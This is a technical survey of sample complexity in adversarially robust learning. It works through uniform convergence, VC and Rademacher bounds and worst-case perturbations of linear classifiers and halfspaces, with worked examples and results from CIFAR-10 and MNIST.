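# Linear classifiers as a test of uniform convergence in adversarially robust learning

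## Robust learning, uniform convergence and the linear case

Adversarially robust learning is the branch of statistical learning theory that studies classifiers whose inputs an adversary may alter slightly. A robust classifier has to correctly label a typical input and every other input within some small distance of it. Researchers try to work out how many more training examples this requires than ordinary classification, where only the typical input matters. Most of their answers rely on uniform convergence, a guarantee that errors on the training set are close to errors on new data for every classifier in a class at the same time. These answers are hard to check for neural networks. Linear classifiers, which multiply each coordinate of the input by a weight and add up the results, make the check possible because a short formula gives their worst perturbation.

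### The gap on CIFAR-10

The theory grew out of an observation about images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes. During training they attacked every picture with small changes to its pixels. Under attack, the network classified the training pictures almost perfectly but only 47% of the test pictures correctly, a gap of about 50 points. Its test accuracy without an attack was about 87%, so the failure was specific to robustness. The same procedure on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, gave about 90% robust test accuracy and a small gap. The gap therefore depends on the data as well as the method.

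Robust accuracy has since risen considerably, but not with plain adversarial training. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that can change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 models on the leaderboard, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The best one uses the technique from *MeanSparse* (2024), which blocks small variations of a trained network's internal features around their mean. It reaches 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% without. In *DIGN*, Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) used plain adversarial training on the original pictures as a baseline. A small wide residual network reached 48.96% under AutoAttack, and a larger one reached 44.56%. Their own method reaches 76.11%, but it adds random noise to each input at prediction time. RobustBench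 excludes such defences because adaptive attacks frequently break them, as Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*.

The gap between robust training and test accuracy has narrowed too, but this is not altogether encouraging, because newer networks fit the training set less well. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo et al., 2026) compared eight methods on CIFAR-10, including its own, and found robust accuracy 2.86 to 10.36 points higher on training pictures than on test pictures. Adding these gaps to the test accuracies gives robust training accuracies of only 64% to 68%, so these networks do not come close to fitting the training set under attack, whereas the 2018 network did. Longer training can widen the gap again. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial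 Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) trained a smaller residual network for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. Its robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108 and then fell, while its robust training accuracy kept rising. This effect, called robust overfitting, was worse for larger perturbations.

More data helps, as the title of the 2018 paper suggests. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% robust accuracy with 300 million synthetic pictures, six thousand times the size of the original training set. Huang and colleagues call training on such pictures "arguably the most effective" remedy for robust overfitting. These results are weaker evidence than they seem that robust learning simply needs a larger sample, because the picture generator in the standard recipe learns from no additional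 real pictures. The number of independent draws from the true distribution, which is the sample size in the theory, therefore stays at 50,000. The benefit of more data may also be limited. The scaling laws that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted level off near 90%, about how well people did in their small human study, since some attacked pictures no longer match their labels.

### Examples, perturbations and two kinds of risk

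Formally, the learner receives n training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), drawn independently from one unknown distribution, where x is a vector of d numbers and y is a label, +1 or −1. The learner has a class H of candidate classifiers, such as all networks with a given architecture. The natural risk of a classifier h is the probability that h(x) ≠ y on a fresh draw.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, add to this set-up a perturbation set U(x) for each input x, the set of inputs that the adversary may substitute for x. The robust risk of h is the probability that h(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ in U(x). When U(x) contains only x, robust risk equals natural risk. Usually U(x) is the ball of all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε in some norm, where ε is the attack radius. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change in any single coordinate,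 and the ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance. RobustBench's limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞. The adversary acts only after training, and the training examples are clean.

For example, let x be uniform between −1 and 1, with label +1 when x ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. Let H be the set of threshold classifiers, where the classifier with threshold a outputs +1 exactly when x ≥ a. The threshold at zero has natural risk 0. With ε = 0.1, however, the adversary can push any input within 0.1 of zero across the threshold. These inputs cover a length of 0.2 in an interval of length 2, so the robust risk is 0.1, and no other threshold has a lower robust risk.

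Theorists call a problem realizable when some member of H has zero robust risk, and agnostic when they make no such assumption. The threshold problem above is not realizable, although it would become so if no inputs fell within 0.1 of zero. Images probably belong on the agnostic side as well. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 robust networks of one architecture, with six methods and ten random seeds each, and stopped each at its best epoch. All 60 misclassified the same 1,697 training pictures. For a much smaller architecture the number was 8,979. (This is a finding about what training arrives at, and a better member of the class might still exist.)

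The sample complexity n(α, δ) is the number of examples needed to guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, a robust risk within α of the best in H. In the threshold example, the robust risk must be at most 0.1 + α. Unless stated otherwise, the guarantee must hold for every distribution. Fixing a distribution changes the problem, sometimes substantially, because the learner can then exploit its specific properties.

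The obvious way to learn is robust empirical risk minimization, robust ERM for short: choose the classifier in H with the fewest robust errors on the training set. Error counts are awkward to minimize, so in practice people replace them with a smooth loss ℓ and solve

minimize over h in H: (1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ in U(xᵢ) of ℓ(h(x′), yᵢ).

This is adversarial training, and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) treats robust ERM as its formal counterpart. For networks, the usual way to approximate the inner maximum is projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves every coordinate of the input a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back into the ball if it has left it, and repeats. Ten steps of size 2/255 are common for ε = 8/255. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights only after these steps, so each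 training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### Uniform convergence

A classifier can have low training error by luck, and choosing the classifier with the lowest training error makes such a choice more likely. Suppose the labels are coin flips, so that every classifier has a true error of 1/2. A single classifier, fixed in advance, labels ten examples correctly with probability 1/1024. Among 1,000 classifiers whose predictions are independent, at least one labels all ten correctly with probability 62%. A learner that picks this classifier gets zero training error, but the true error is still 1/2.

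Uniform convergence rules this out. It holds at level α/2 if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the empirical risk and the true risk differ by at most α/2 for all classifiers in H simultaneously. Let h be the classifier that robust ERM picks and g the best one in H. The true risk of h is at most its empirical risk plus α/2. The empirical risk of h is at most that of g, because h is the minimizer. The empirical risk of g is at most its true risk plus α/2. The true risk of h is therefore within α of the true risk of g. The same argument works for robust and natural risk, so the remaining question is how large n must be for uniform convergence to hold.

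For a finite class, the number of examples needed can be calculated from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation. With probability 95%, 738 examples are enough to estimate the risk of one fixed classifier to within 0.05, and 2,120 are enough to do so for 1,000 classifiers at once. The class is a thousand times larger but needs less than three times as many examples, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of classifiers. Infinite classes need another measure of size, and two are in common use.

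The **VC dimension** V of a class is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds on the line have V = 1. A single point can get either label, depending on which side of it the threshold lies, but for two points x₁ < x₂, no threshold gives +1 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. In ordinary learning, on the order of (V + log(1/δ))/α² examples suffice for uniform convergence.

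The robust counterpart replaces each classifier with its robust error indicator, which equals 1 on an example (x, y) if the classifier mislabels some x′ in U(x), and 0 otherwise. The VC dimension of these indicators is the adversarial VC dimension. If this dimension is finite, robust ERM learns the class from a number of examples that grows linearly with the dimension, as Montasser and colleagues note.

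For thresholds it is again 1. A threshold a makes a robust error on a positive example at x₁ when a > x₁ − ε, and on a negative example at x₂ when a ≤ x₂ + ε. It can get both wrong only if x₁ − ε < x₂ + ε, and both right only if x₁ − ε > x₂ + ε, so no pair of examples with opposite labels allows all four outcomes. Two examples with the same label do not either, because one of them has a robust error whenever the other does.

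**Rademacher complexity.** VC dimension ignores where the training points actually lie. Rademacher complexity takes them into account, by measuring how well a class can match random noise on the sample. Toss a fair coin for each training point zᵢ to get a sign σᵢ, +1 or −1, and find the function in the class F that correlates best with these signs. Averaging over the coin tosses gives

Rad(F) = (1/n) · E[ sup over f in F of Σᵢ σᵢ f(zᵢ) ].

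In the earlier example of thresholds on two points, thresholds can reproduce three of the four sign patterns exactly, and the best sum for each of these is 2. No threshold produces the pattern (+1, −1), for which the best sum is 0. The average over the four patterns is 1.5, and dividing by n = 2 gives 0.75. A class with a single function would score 0, and a class that realizes all four patterns would score 1.

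The standard generalization bound, which Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) state in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, concerns losses between 0 and 1. Write ℓ(H) for the class of functions (x, y) ↦ ℓ(h(x), y), one for each classifier h in H. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

true risk ≤ empirical risk + 2 Rad(ℓ(H)) + 3 √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

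Replacing each loss with its largest value over U(x) gives the same inequality for robust risk. The Rademacher complexity of the resulting class of functions is called the adversarial Rademacher complexity.

For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term of this bound is 0.018. Yin and colleagues quote about 96% robust accuracy in training and 47% in testing for a residual network. This gap of 49 points leaves roughly 0.47 for the middle term, so the adversarial complexity must be at least about 0.24, unless the training set was unusually unlucky. The highest possible complexity for a class of zero-one losses is 0.5, at which point the bound is useless. Schmidt and colleagues measured 87% natural accuracy on the test set, so the gap in natural accuracy is at most 13 points, and the lower limit it implies for the complexity is no more than 0.06. The actual complexities could well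 be higher than these lower limits.

However sharp the estimate of the complexity, a bound of this kind assigns one number to the whole class. If H is the set of all networks of a given architecture, it contains the network of Wei and colleagues at both epoch 108 and epoch 200. The bound on the gap is therefore the same for both, although the actual gap grew between those epochs. According to Yin and colleagues, Rademacher complexity is a tight measure, up to constants, of the largest gap in the class. The classifier with that gap may be one that training would never produce.

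Uniform convergence also favours proper learners such as robust ERM, which always output a member of H. An improper learner may return something else, such as the majority vote of three members. If H consists of half-planes, the region that wins such a vote usually has a bent boundary, so no single half-plane matches it. Proper learners suffice for every class of finite VC dimension in ordinary learning, but Montasser and colleagues proved that they do not always suffice in robust learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri's improper voting scheme learns every such class robustly at the ordinary rate, up to constants. We cannot tell from uniform convergence over H whether an improper learner needs fewer examples than robust ERM.

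### The worst perturbation of a linear classifier

A linear classifier has a weight vector w and predicts the sign of the inner product ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The score y⟨w, x⟩ is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong, so the adversary wants to make it as small as possible within the ball of radius ε. Write the altered input as x′ = x + u with ‖u‖ ≤ ε. The score becomes y⟨w, x⟩ + y⟨w, u⟩, and the adversary controls only the last part. Since the ball contains −u whenever it contains u, the label y makes no difference to how far the score can fall. The largest possible drop is ε times the largest value of ⟨w, u⟩ over all u of norm at most 1. That largest value is by definition the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗. Hence

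min over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of y⟨w, x′⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖∗.

In an ℓ∞ attack, the adversary can move every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction, so the damage is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is the ℓ1 norm of w, and ℓ1 is the dual of ℓ∞. In an ℓ2 attack, the adversary does the most damage by moving directly against w, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

For w = (3, −4, 12) and an input x = (1, 0.5, 0.5) with label y = +1, the score is 3 − 2 + 6 = 7. The ℓ1 norm of w is 3 + 4 + 12 = 19, and its ℓ2 norm is √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13.

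| Attack | Dual norm of w | Worst x′ at ε = 0.2 | Worst score at ε = 0.2 | Worst score at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 19 | (0.8, 0.7, 0.3) | 7 − 3.8 = 3.2 | 7 − 9.5 = −2.5 |
| ℓ2 | 13 | (0.954, 0.562, 0.315) | 7 − 2.6 = 4.4 | 7 − 6.5 = 0.5 |

The ℓ∞ attack causes a robust error on this example once the radius reaches 7/19 ≈ 0.37, and the ℓ2 attack does so once it reaches 7/13 ≈ 0.54. At radius 0.5, the classifier therefore makes a robust error under the ℓ∞ attack but not under the ℓ2 attack.

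In high dimension the contrast becomes drastic. A CIFAR-10 picture has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates. A weight vector of ℓ2 norm 1 that spreads its weight evenly over all of them has an ℓ1 norm of √3072 ≈ 55. At ε = 8/255 the ℓ∞ adversary can lower its score by 1.74, and an ℓ2 adversary with the same radius by 0.03. (The same number ε describes a far larger set of perturbations in ℓ∞ than in ℓ2, so this is no surprise, but it is where the dimension enters the robust bounds for linear classifiers.)

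The formula also removes the inner maximum from training. If the loss is φ(y⟨w, x⟩) for a nonincreasing function φ, the worst loss over the ball is φ(y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖∗). Yin and colleagues use this simplification for ℓ∞ attacks. If φ is also convex, as the logistic loss is, the robust training problem remains convex in w, and a standard solver can find its minimum.

Linear classifiers can still have a gap between robust training risk and robust test risk. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) uses the ℓ2 formula for robust logistic regression on synthetic data, with 100 examples divided among ten cooperating agents. In this experiment too, the gap grew with ε, and it also grew with the number of training iterations.

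Networks have no such formula. Even with a single hidden layer, finding the worst x′ means maximizing a non-concave function over the ball, which can be hard. PGD finds a bad x′ but not necessarily the worst, so the robust accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper bound on the true value, and stronger attacks keep lowering it. Bartoldson and colleagues found a difference of about one percentage point between a 40-step PGD attack and AutoAttack. The difference is larger for the noise-based defence of Ye and colleagues, which has a robust accuracy of 79.57% under a 20-step attack and 76.11% under AutoAttack. For a network, both values used to calculate the gap are therefore approximate, and the complexity of the class is known only through bounds. For a given linear classifier, the robust error on any sample can be computed exactly, and the complexity of the class can be determined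 up to constants.

### Three questions for every case

Each case in the following sections combines a class of classifiers with a type of attack. For each case, uniform convergence gives a sample size, and we can ask three questions about that size.

The bound always holds, but it can be uninformative. For example, a right-hand side of 1.3 only limits a probability to below 1.3, which is true of every probability. The bound is sufficient when some finite number of examples brings the robust risk of robust ERM within α of the lowest robust risk in H.

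Showing that a sample complexity bound is tight requires a lower bound, a proof that learning fails with substantially fewer examples. A large adversarial complexity doesn't prove this, because it shows only that uniform convergence is slow, and learning may be possible without uniform convergence. Montasser and colleagues point out that uniform convergence is necessary for ordinary distribution-free classification but not for learning problems in general, and that robust learning falls under the general case. It also matters whether the lower bound covers every learner or only those that output a linear classifier.

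*Does uniform convergence account for the difference between robust and natural learning?* Answering this means comparing two ratios, and a ratio of Rademacher complexities must be squared to give a ratio of sample sizes. Rademacher complexity typically shrinks like C/√n, where n is the number of examples and C depends on the class and the data, so reaching a given accuracy α takes a number of examples proportional to C². If the attack triples the complexity, the bound predicts nine times as many examples. With VC dimension, the predicted number grows linearly, so a threefold increase in the dimension predicts three times as many.

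Even if the bound for robust learning is tight, this ratio will be wrong if the bound for natural learning is loose. Suppose the robust bound is 900 examples and learning takes 900, while the natural bound is 400 and learning takes only 100. The predicted ratio is 2.25, but the true ratio is 9. The ratio is the comparison most relevant to CIFAR-10, where the puzzle was how much larger the robust gap was than the natural one.

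## Halfspaces measured by VC dimension

In the first case, the weights are unbounded and the data can follow any distribution. Schmidt and colleagues had left open how many examples robust learning needs when the guarantee must hold for every distribution. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) settled this for halfspaces, the linear classifiers that predict the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ − b, where the offset b allows the boundary to miss the origin. It proved that the adversarial VC dimension of halfspaces in d dimensions is d + 1, the same as their ordinary VC dimension, for every ℓp norm and every attack radius ε. The resulting sample size therefore does not depend on ε.

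### The corrupted classifier

The proof accounts for the adversary by changing the classifier instead of the data. It replaces each classifier h with a corrupted version that outputs +1 at an input x if h is +1 on all of U(x), and −1 if h is −1 on all of U(x). If h takes both values on U(x), the corrupted version outputs a third symbol, ⊥, which always counts as an error. When h is a halfspace and U(x) is a ball of radius ε around x, the corrupted version outputs ⊥ in a band extending ε to either side of the original boundary, +1 beyond the band on one side, and −1 beyond it on the other.

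The robust risk of h equals the natural risk of its corrupted version. To see this, take one example (x, y). If h outputs y on all of U(x), the adversary fails and the corrupted classifier also outputs y. Otherwise h gives the wrong label somewhere in U(x), so the adversary succeeds, and the corrupted classifier outputs either the wrong label or ⊥. The two kinds of error therefore coincide on every example, in the training set as well as in the distribution. Robust ERM over halfspaces is ordinary ERM over corrupted halfspaces. (The learner still outputs h. The corrupted version exists only in the analysis.)

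With two outputs, a class can produce every pattern of labels on a set of points exactly when it can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers, whatever the true labels are. This equivalence fails for corrupted classifiers because their third output, ⊥, is wrong under both labels. The definition of the adversarial VC dimension therefore uses robust errors instead of labels, and whether a class can produce every pattern of errors can depend on the true labels.

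### Signed distance and the upper bound

By the formula for the worst perturbation, a halfspace is robustly right on (x, y) when y(⟨w, x⟩ − b) is greater than ε‖w‖∗. Dividing by ‖w‖∗ gives the signed distance

s = y(⟨w, x⟩ − b) / ‖w‖∗.

The signed distance s is the distance from x to the boundary, measured in the norm of the attack, with a positive sign when x lies on the correct side and a negative sign when it lies on the wrong side. For w = (3, 4), b = 5 and x = (3, 1) with label +1, w·x − b = 8, so s is 8/5 = 1.6 in ℓ2 and 8/7 ≈ 1.14 in ℓ∞. The halfspace is robustly correct at x exactly when s > ε.

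Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not change the classifier, so we can assume ‖w‖∗ = 1. The signed distance is then a linear function of the d + 1 numbers in (w, b), which is why the adversary cannot raise the VC dimension.

Take any d + 2 labelled examples. The conditions Σ aᵢ = 0 and Σ aᵢxᵢ = 0 are d + 1 linear equations in the d + 2 unknowns aᵢ, so they have a solution in which not every aᵢ is zero. Such a solution is an affine dependence among the points. Set cᵢ = aᵢyᵢ. For every halfspace,

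Σ cᵢsᵢ = ⟨w, Σ aᵢxᵢ⟩ − b Σ aᵢ = 0.

If the cᵢ add up to a negative number, we can reverse the sign of every aᵢ. Their sum is then at least zero, so at least one of them is positive.

Now suppose that some halfspace is robustly right wherever cᵢ > 0 and robustly wrong wherever cᵢ < 0. Every product cᵢ(sᵢ − ε) is then at least zero, and at least one is positive, so their sum is positive. But the sum equals 0 − ε Σ cᵢ, which cannot be positive. No halfspace produces this pattern, and the adversarial VC dimension is at most d + 1. (A constant classifier has w = 0 and no boundary. The same sum, with −byᵢ in place of sᵢ and 0 in place of ε, covers it.)

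For d = 1, mark the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line and label them +1, −1 and +1. The affine dependence is (1, −2, 1), so c = (1, 2, 1), and the missing pattern is the one with all three answers right. This is easy to see on the drawing, since a single boundary cannot separate the middle point from both of its neighbours. The opposite pattern, with all three wrong, is also impossible in ordinary learning. An adversary with ε = 1 makes it possible: put the boundary at 1, and all three points lie on the road. So the attack can add patterns, but it never completes the set of eight. (The thresholds of the previous section had dimension 1, not 2, because they always put the positive side on the right.)

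Suppose the corners of a square in the plane are labelled +1 at the ends of one diagonal and −1 at the ends of the other. To get all four right, a halfspace needs both positive corners beyond one edge of the margin around its boundary and both negative corners beyond the other edge. The centre of the square is the midpoint of both diagonals, so it would have to lie on both sides of the margin, which is impossible.

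Cullina and colleagues use this picture to give a second proof, which works however the classifier labels points exactly on its boundary. They split the examples into two groups by the sign of aᵢ, then move each example by an allowed perturbation so that a weighted average of the first group equals a weighted average of the second. A halfspace with the forbidden pattern would have to give this shared average both labels.

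### The lower bound, and unbounded perturbations

It remains to find d + 1 examples on which every pattern occurs. Any d + 1 affinely independent points, such as the origin and the d unit vectors, will do if they are all labeled +1. Ordinary halfspaces can pick out any subset of these points. A halfspace is robustly right on a positive example x when ⟨w, x⟩ > b + ε‖w‖∗, and this region is itself a halfspace, with its boundary ε further in. Lowering the offset of an ordinary halfspace by ε‖w‖∗ therefore gives one that is robustly right on exactly the points the original picked out. This works for every ε, so the adversarial VC dimension is exactly d + 1.

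Cullina and colleagues instead spread the points until every pair is at least three radii apart, and state that every choice of labels then works. This can fail in high dimension. If six points in five dimensions are each 3ε from all the others in ℓ2, the gap between any three and the remaining three is only about 1.73ε, but robust separation requires more than 2ε. The theorem still holds, because one suitable choice of labels is enough.

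The full theorem covers any perturbation set U(x) = x + B in which B is closed, convex and symmetric about the origin. B may contain whole lines, along which the adversary can move an input any distance. If V_B is the largest linear subspace inside B, the adversarial VC dimension is d + 1 − dim(V_B).

Suppose an adversary in the plane can change the first coordinate without limit and the second by at most ε. A halfspace whose boundary is not horizontal misclassifies every input under attack, because the adversary can always push the input across the boundary. These halfspaces all produce the same pattern, in which every answer is wrong. They add nothing to the dimension, because the pattern that the proof shows to be missing always contains at least one right answer. The remaining halfspaces have horizontal boundaries and behave like halfspaces on a line, so their dimension is 2 + 1 − 1 =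 2. The stronger adversary raises the lowest achievable robust risk but lowers the dimension.

For other classes, an adversary can increase the VC dimension. Cullina and colleagues consider classifiers on a grid of integer points in d dimensions that each output +1 at one grid point and −1 everywhere else. No classifier in this class labels two points +1, so V = 1. Under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 1, each classifier makes robust errors on all the negative examples in a block around its point. In the plane, take negative examples at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The classifier at (1, 1) is right on both, the one at (0, 0) is wrong on both, and those at (0, 1) and (1, 0) are each wrong on one. The same construction in d dimensions gives an adversarial VC dimension of at least d, and some other classes with V = 1 have an infinite adversarial VC dimension. The result for halfspaces therefore depends on their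 geometry.

### What the bound predicts

The sample complexity bound of Cullina and colleagues, with V now standing for the adversarial VC dimension, is

n(α, δ) ≤ C (V log(V/α) + log(1/δ)) / α²,

where C is a universal constant whose value they do not give. The proof counts patterns. On n examples, a class of dimension V produces at most (en/V)^V patterns of right and wrong, where e ≈ 2.718, and a standard lemma turns the logarithm of this number into a bound on the Rademacher complexity. A sharper technique removes the logarithmic factor. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, state the result as uniform convergence from on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/α² examples.

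An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so V = 785. With δ = 0.05, the two formulas give the following numbers, before each is multiplied by its own constant.

| Excess risk α | With the logarithm | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 704,000 | 78,800 |
| 0.05 | 3.03 million | 315,000 |
| 0.01 | 88.5 million | 7.88 million |

The dimension and α account for almost all of this. Tightening δ from 0.05 to 0.001 adds less than 0.1% to the first column. Putting numbers into the steps of the proof gives about 1.65 million examples for α = 0.1, which corresponds to a constant of C ≈ 2.3. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that the bound actually requires many more examples than the 60,000 training images in MNIST.

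The bound gives a finite sample size for every distribution. Once the logarithm is removed, it is also tight up to constants for the worst distribution. In ordinary agnostic learning, every learner, proper or not, needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/α² examples for some distribution on d + 1 points. If we move these points far enough apart, halfspaces can label them in every way with no point within ε of the boundary, so robust learning is at least as hard as ordinary learning. Since neither ε nor the norm appears in the formula, the predicted ratio of robust to natural sample size is 1. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) likewise describes the two sample complexities as essentially the same.

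Pictures have pixel values between 0 and 1, so they can't be moved far apart, and the bound can be very loose for them. Under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 1/2, the adversary can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier is robustly right on both a positive and a negative example. One of the two constant classifiers is therefore optimal, and the learner only has to find out which label is more common. With 738 examples (the number calculated earlier for estimating a single risk to within 0.05), it gets within 0.1 of the optimum with probability 95%. The adversarial VC dimension is still 785, so uniform convergence still takes a number of examples proportional to d.

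### Does this explain the observed gap?

Yin and colleagues object that an unchanged VC dimension does not explain why robust generalization is hard in practice, and they use bounds that depend on the size of the weights instead. The objection is a little unfair, since they motivate it with the 49-point gap of a residual network, and the theorem is about halfspaces. But it holds for halfspaces too, because the two sample sizes can have the same upper bound and still differ on a particular distribution.

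A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Half of the inputs are labeled positive and are uniform between 1 and 2, the other half are labeled negative and are uniform between −2 and −1, and ε = 1. The learner places its boundary halfway between the smallest positive and the largest negative training example. This rule makes no natural or robust errors on the training set, so it is both an ordinary ERM and a robust ERM.

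Once the sample contains both classes, the boundary lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the natural risk is zero. Six examples include both classes with probability 97%. The robust risk is |t|/2 when the boundary is at t, so the learner has to place the boundary close to zero. It needs about 150 examples to bring the robust risk below 0.01 with probability 95%, and about 1,500 to bring it below 0.001. The VC bound for α = 0.01 is 136,000 times C for both tasks, but the robust task actually needs about 25 times as many examples as the natural one, and this ratio grows without limit as α shrinks.

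The attack makes learning easier in the grey-picture example and much harder here, although it leaves the VC dimension unchanged in both examples. A bound that depends only on this dimension therefore cannot be used to distinguish the two cases. For the worst distribution, uniform convergence gives the correct ratio between robust and natural learning up to constants, but CIFAR-10 is one particular distribution, for which the theorem allows almost any ratio.

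### Computing time

A small sample requirement is of little use unless robust ERM can be carried out on the sample. For halfspaces, the difficulty of robust ERM depends mainly on label noise.

Without noise, when some halfspace is robustly right on the whole training set, the algorithm of Montasser, Goel and colleagues finds one in time polynomial in the number of examples, the dimension and the number of bits in the data. The weight vectors that work form a convex set. Given a candidate w, the algorithm looks for a perturbed training input z with label y that w gets wrong. Every valid w′ satisfies y⟨w′, z⟩ > 0, so the algorithm can rule out w and everything else on its side of a plane. The ellipsoid method uses such cuts to find a valid weight vector. This works for any perturbation set that a fast procedure can separate from points outside it, including every ℓp ball.

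Halfspaces can also be learned robustly under random label noise. Suppose that a halfspace separates the clean data with robustness radius ε, and that each label then flips independently with probability η < 1/2. Montasser, Goel and colleagues replace the error count with a convex loss that falls steeply up to signed distance ε and gently beyond it, with slopes that depend on η. Minimizing this loss takes polynomial time for every ℓp attack and gives a robust risk of at most η + α. Their main theorem is stated for radius ε, but the proof establishes the result only for a slightly smaller radius, (1 − c)ε for any fixed c > 0.

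Agnostic noise, where the wrong labels can follow any pattern, is much harder to handle. The exact problem is intractable, as is ordinary agnostic learning of halfspaces. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore require robustness only at a smaller radius, say 0.9ε, and allow a robust risk of up to 1.1 times the optimum plus α. They assume that the inputs lie in the unit ball of the attack norm. Their algorithm repeatedly picks a random training example that the current halfspace gets wrong and uses it to update an online learner, which makes at most M mistakes on clean data. As long as the current halfspace makes more than 1.1 times as many errors as the best one, each pick has at least a 1 in 11 chance of being an example that the best one gets right. A run with only such picks succeeds, and the algorithm needs a number of runs exponential in M to make one likely.

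For ℓ2 attacks, M is on the order of 1/ε², and the running time is 2^O(1/ε²) times a polynomial in d/α. For ℓ∞ attacks, M has an extra factor of log d, so the running time becomes d^O(1/ε²) times a polynomial in 1/α. With ε = 0.1, the exponent of d is 100 times an unstated constant, so the result is theoretical rather than practical.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that no proper learner can do substantially better under ℓ∞ attacks, and concluded that these are computationally harder than ℓ2 attacks. Their proof assumes a strengthened form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH states that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of three-part logical conditions, takes exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes ETH and therefore the stronger form. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation followed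 within a month. These results don't make robust learning faster in practice. OpenAI's algorithm, which appeared at about the same time, amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits into a computer's memory, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The learning algorithms of 2020 remain valid, but whether learning is computationally harder under ℓ∞ attacks than under ℓ2 attacks is an open question again.

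## Linear classifiers with bounded weights

The VC bound for halfspaces is the same with and without an adversary. Bounds based on the size of the weights do change under attack. The class in this case is

F = { x ↦ ⟨w, x⟩ : ‖w‖_p ≤ W },

where ‖w‖_p is the p-th root of Σ|wⱼ|^p, or the largest |wⱼ| if p = ∞. The adversary can move an input by at most ε in the ℓr norm. Write r* for the dual exponent, which satisfies 1/r + 1/r* = 1. By the formula for the worst perturbation, the attack lowers every score by ε‖w‖_r*. Let F̃ be the class of attacked scores, (x, y) ↦ y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖_r*.

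Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, bounded the Rademacher complexity of F̃ from both sides:

max{ Rad(F), εWD / (2√(2n)) } ≤ Rad(F̃) ≤ Rad(F) + εWD / (2√n),

where D = max(d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), 1).

The attack adds a term proportional to its radius and to the dimension factor D, which is 1 for some combinations of norms and as large as d for others. (The paper's appendix restates the bounds without the maximum in D. In that form the upper bound can fail when p < r*.)

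### From scores to errors

Rescaling w does not change the classifier, so a limit on ‖w‖ excludes nothing when we only count errors. The limit matters when the loss depends on the size of the score. A common choice is the ramp loss, which is 1 for scores up to 0, falls linearly to 0 at a score of γ, and stays at 0 for higher scores. The constant γ is the margin by which the classifier must be right to avoid any loss. The ramp loss is never smaller than the error indicator, so an upper bound on the robust ramp loss also bounds the robust risk.

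The contraction inequality, due to Ledoux and Talagrand, connects the complexity of losses with that of scores. If φ changes by at most L times the change in its argument, then

Rad(φ∘F) ≤ L · Rad(F),

where φ∘F is the class of functions φ(f(z)) with f in F. The ramp loss has L = 1/γ.

To prove the inequality, fix every random sign except the last, and write A(f) for the sum of the first n − 1 terms. The average over the last sign is half the supremum, over all pairs f and g in the class, of

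A(f) + A(g) + φ(f(zₙ)) − φ(g(zₙ)).

The difference of the last two terms is at most L|f(zₙ) − g(zₙ)|. Since f and g range over the same class, we can exchange them whenever f(zₙ) < g(zₙ), so we can drop the absolute value. This leaves the same average with L·f(zₙ) in place of φ(f(zₙ)). Repeating the step for the other examples, one at a time, replaces every φ(f(zᵢ)) with L·f(zᵢ).

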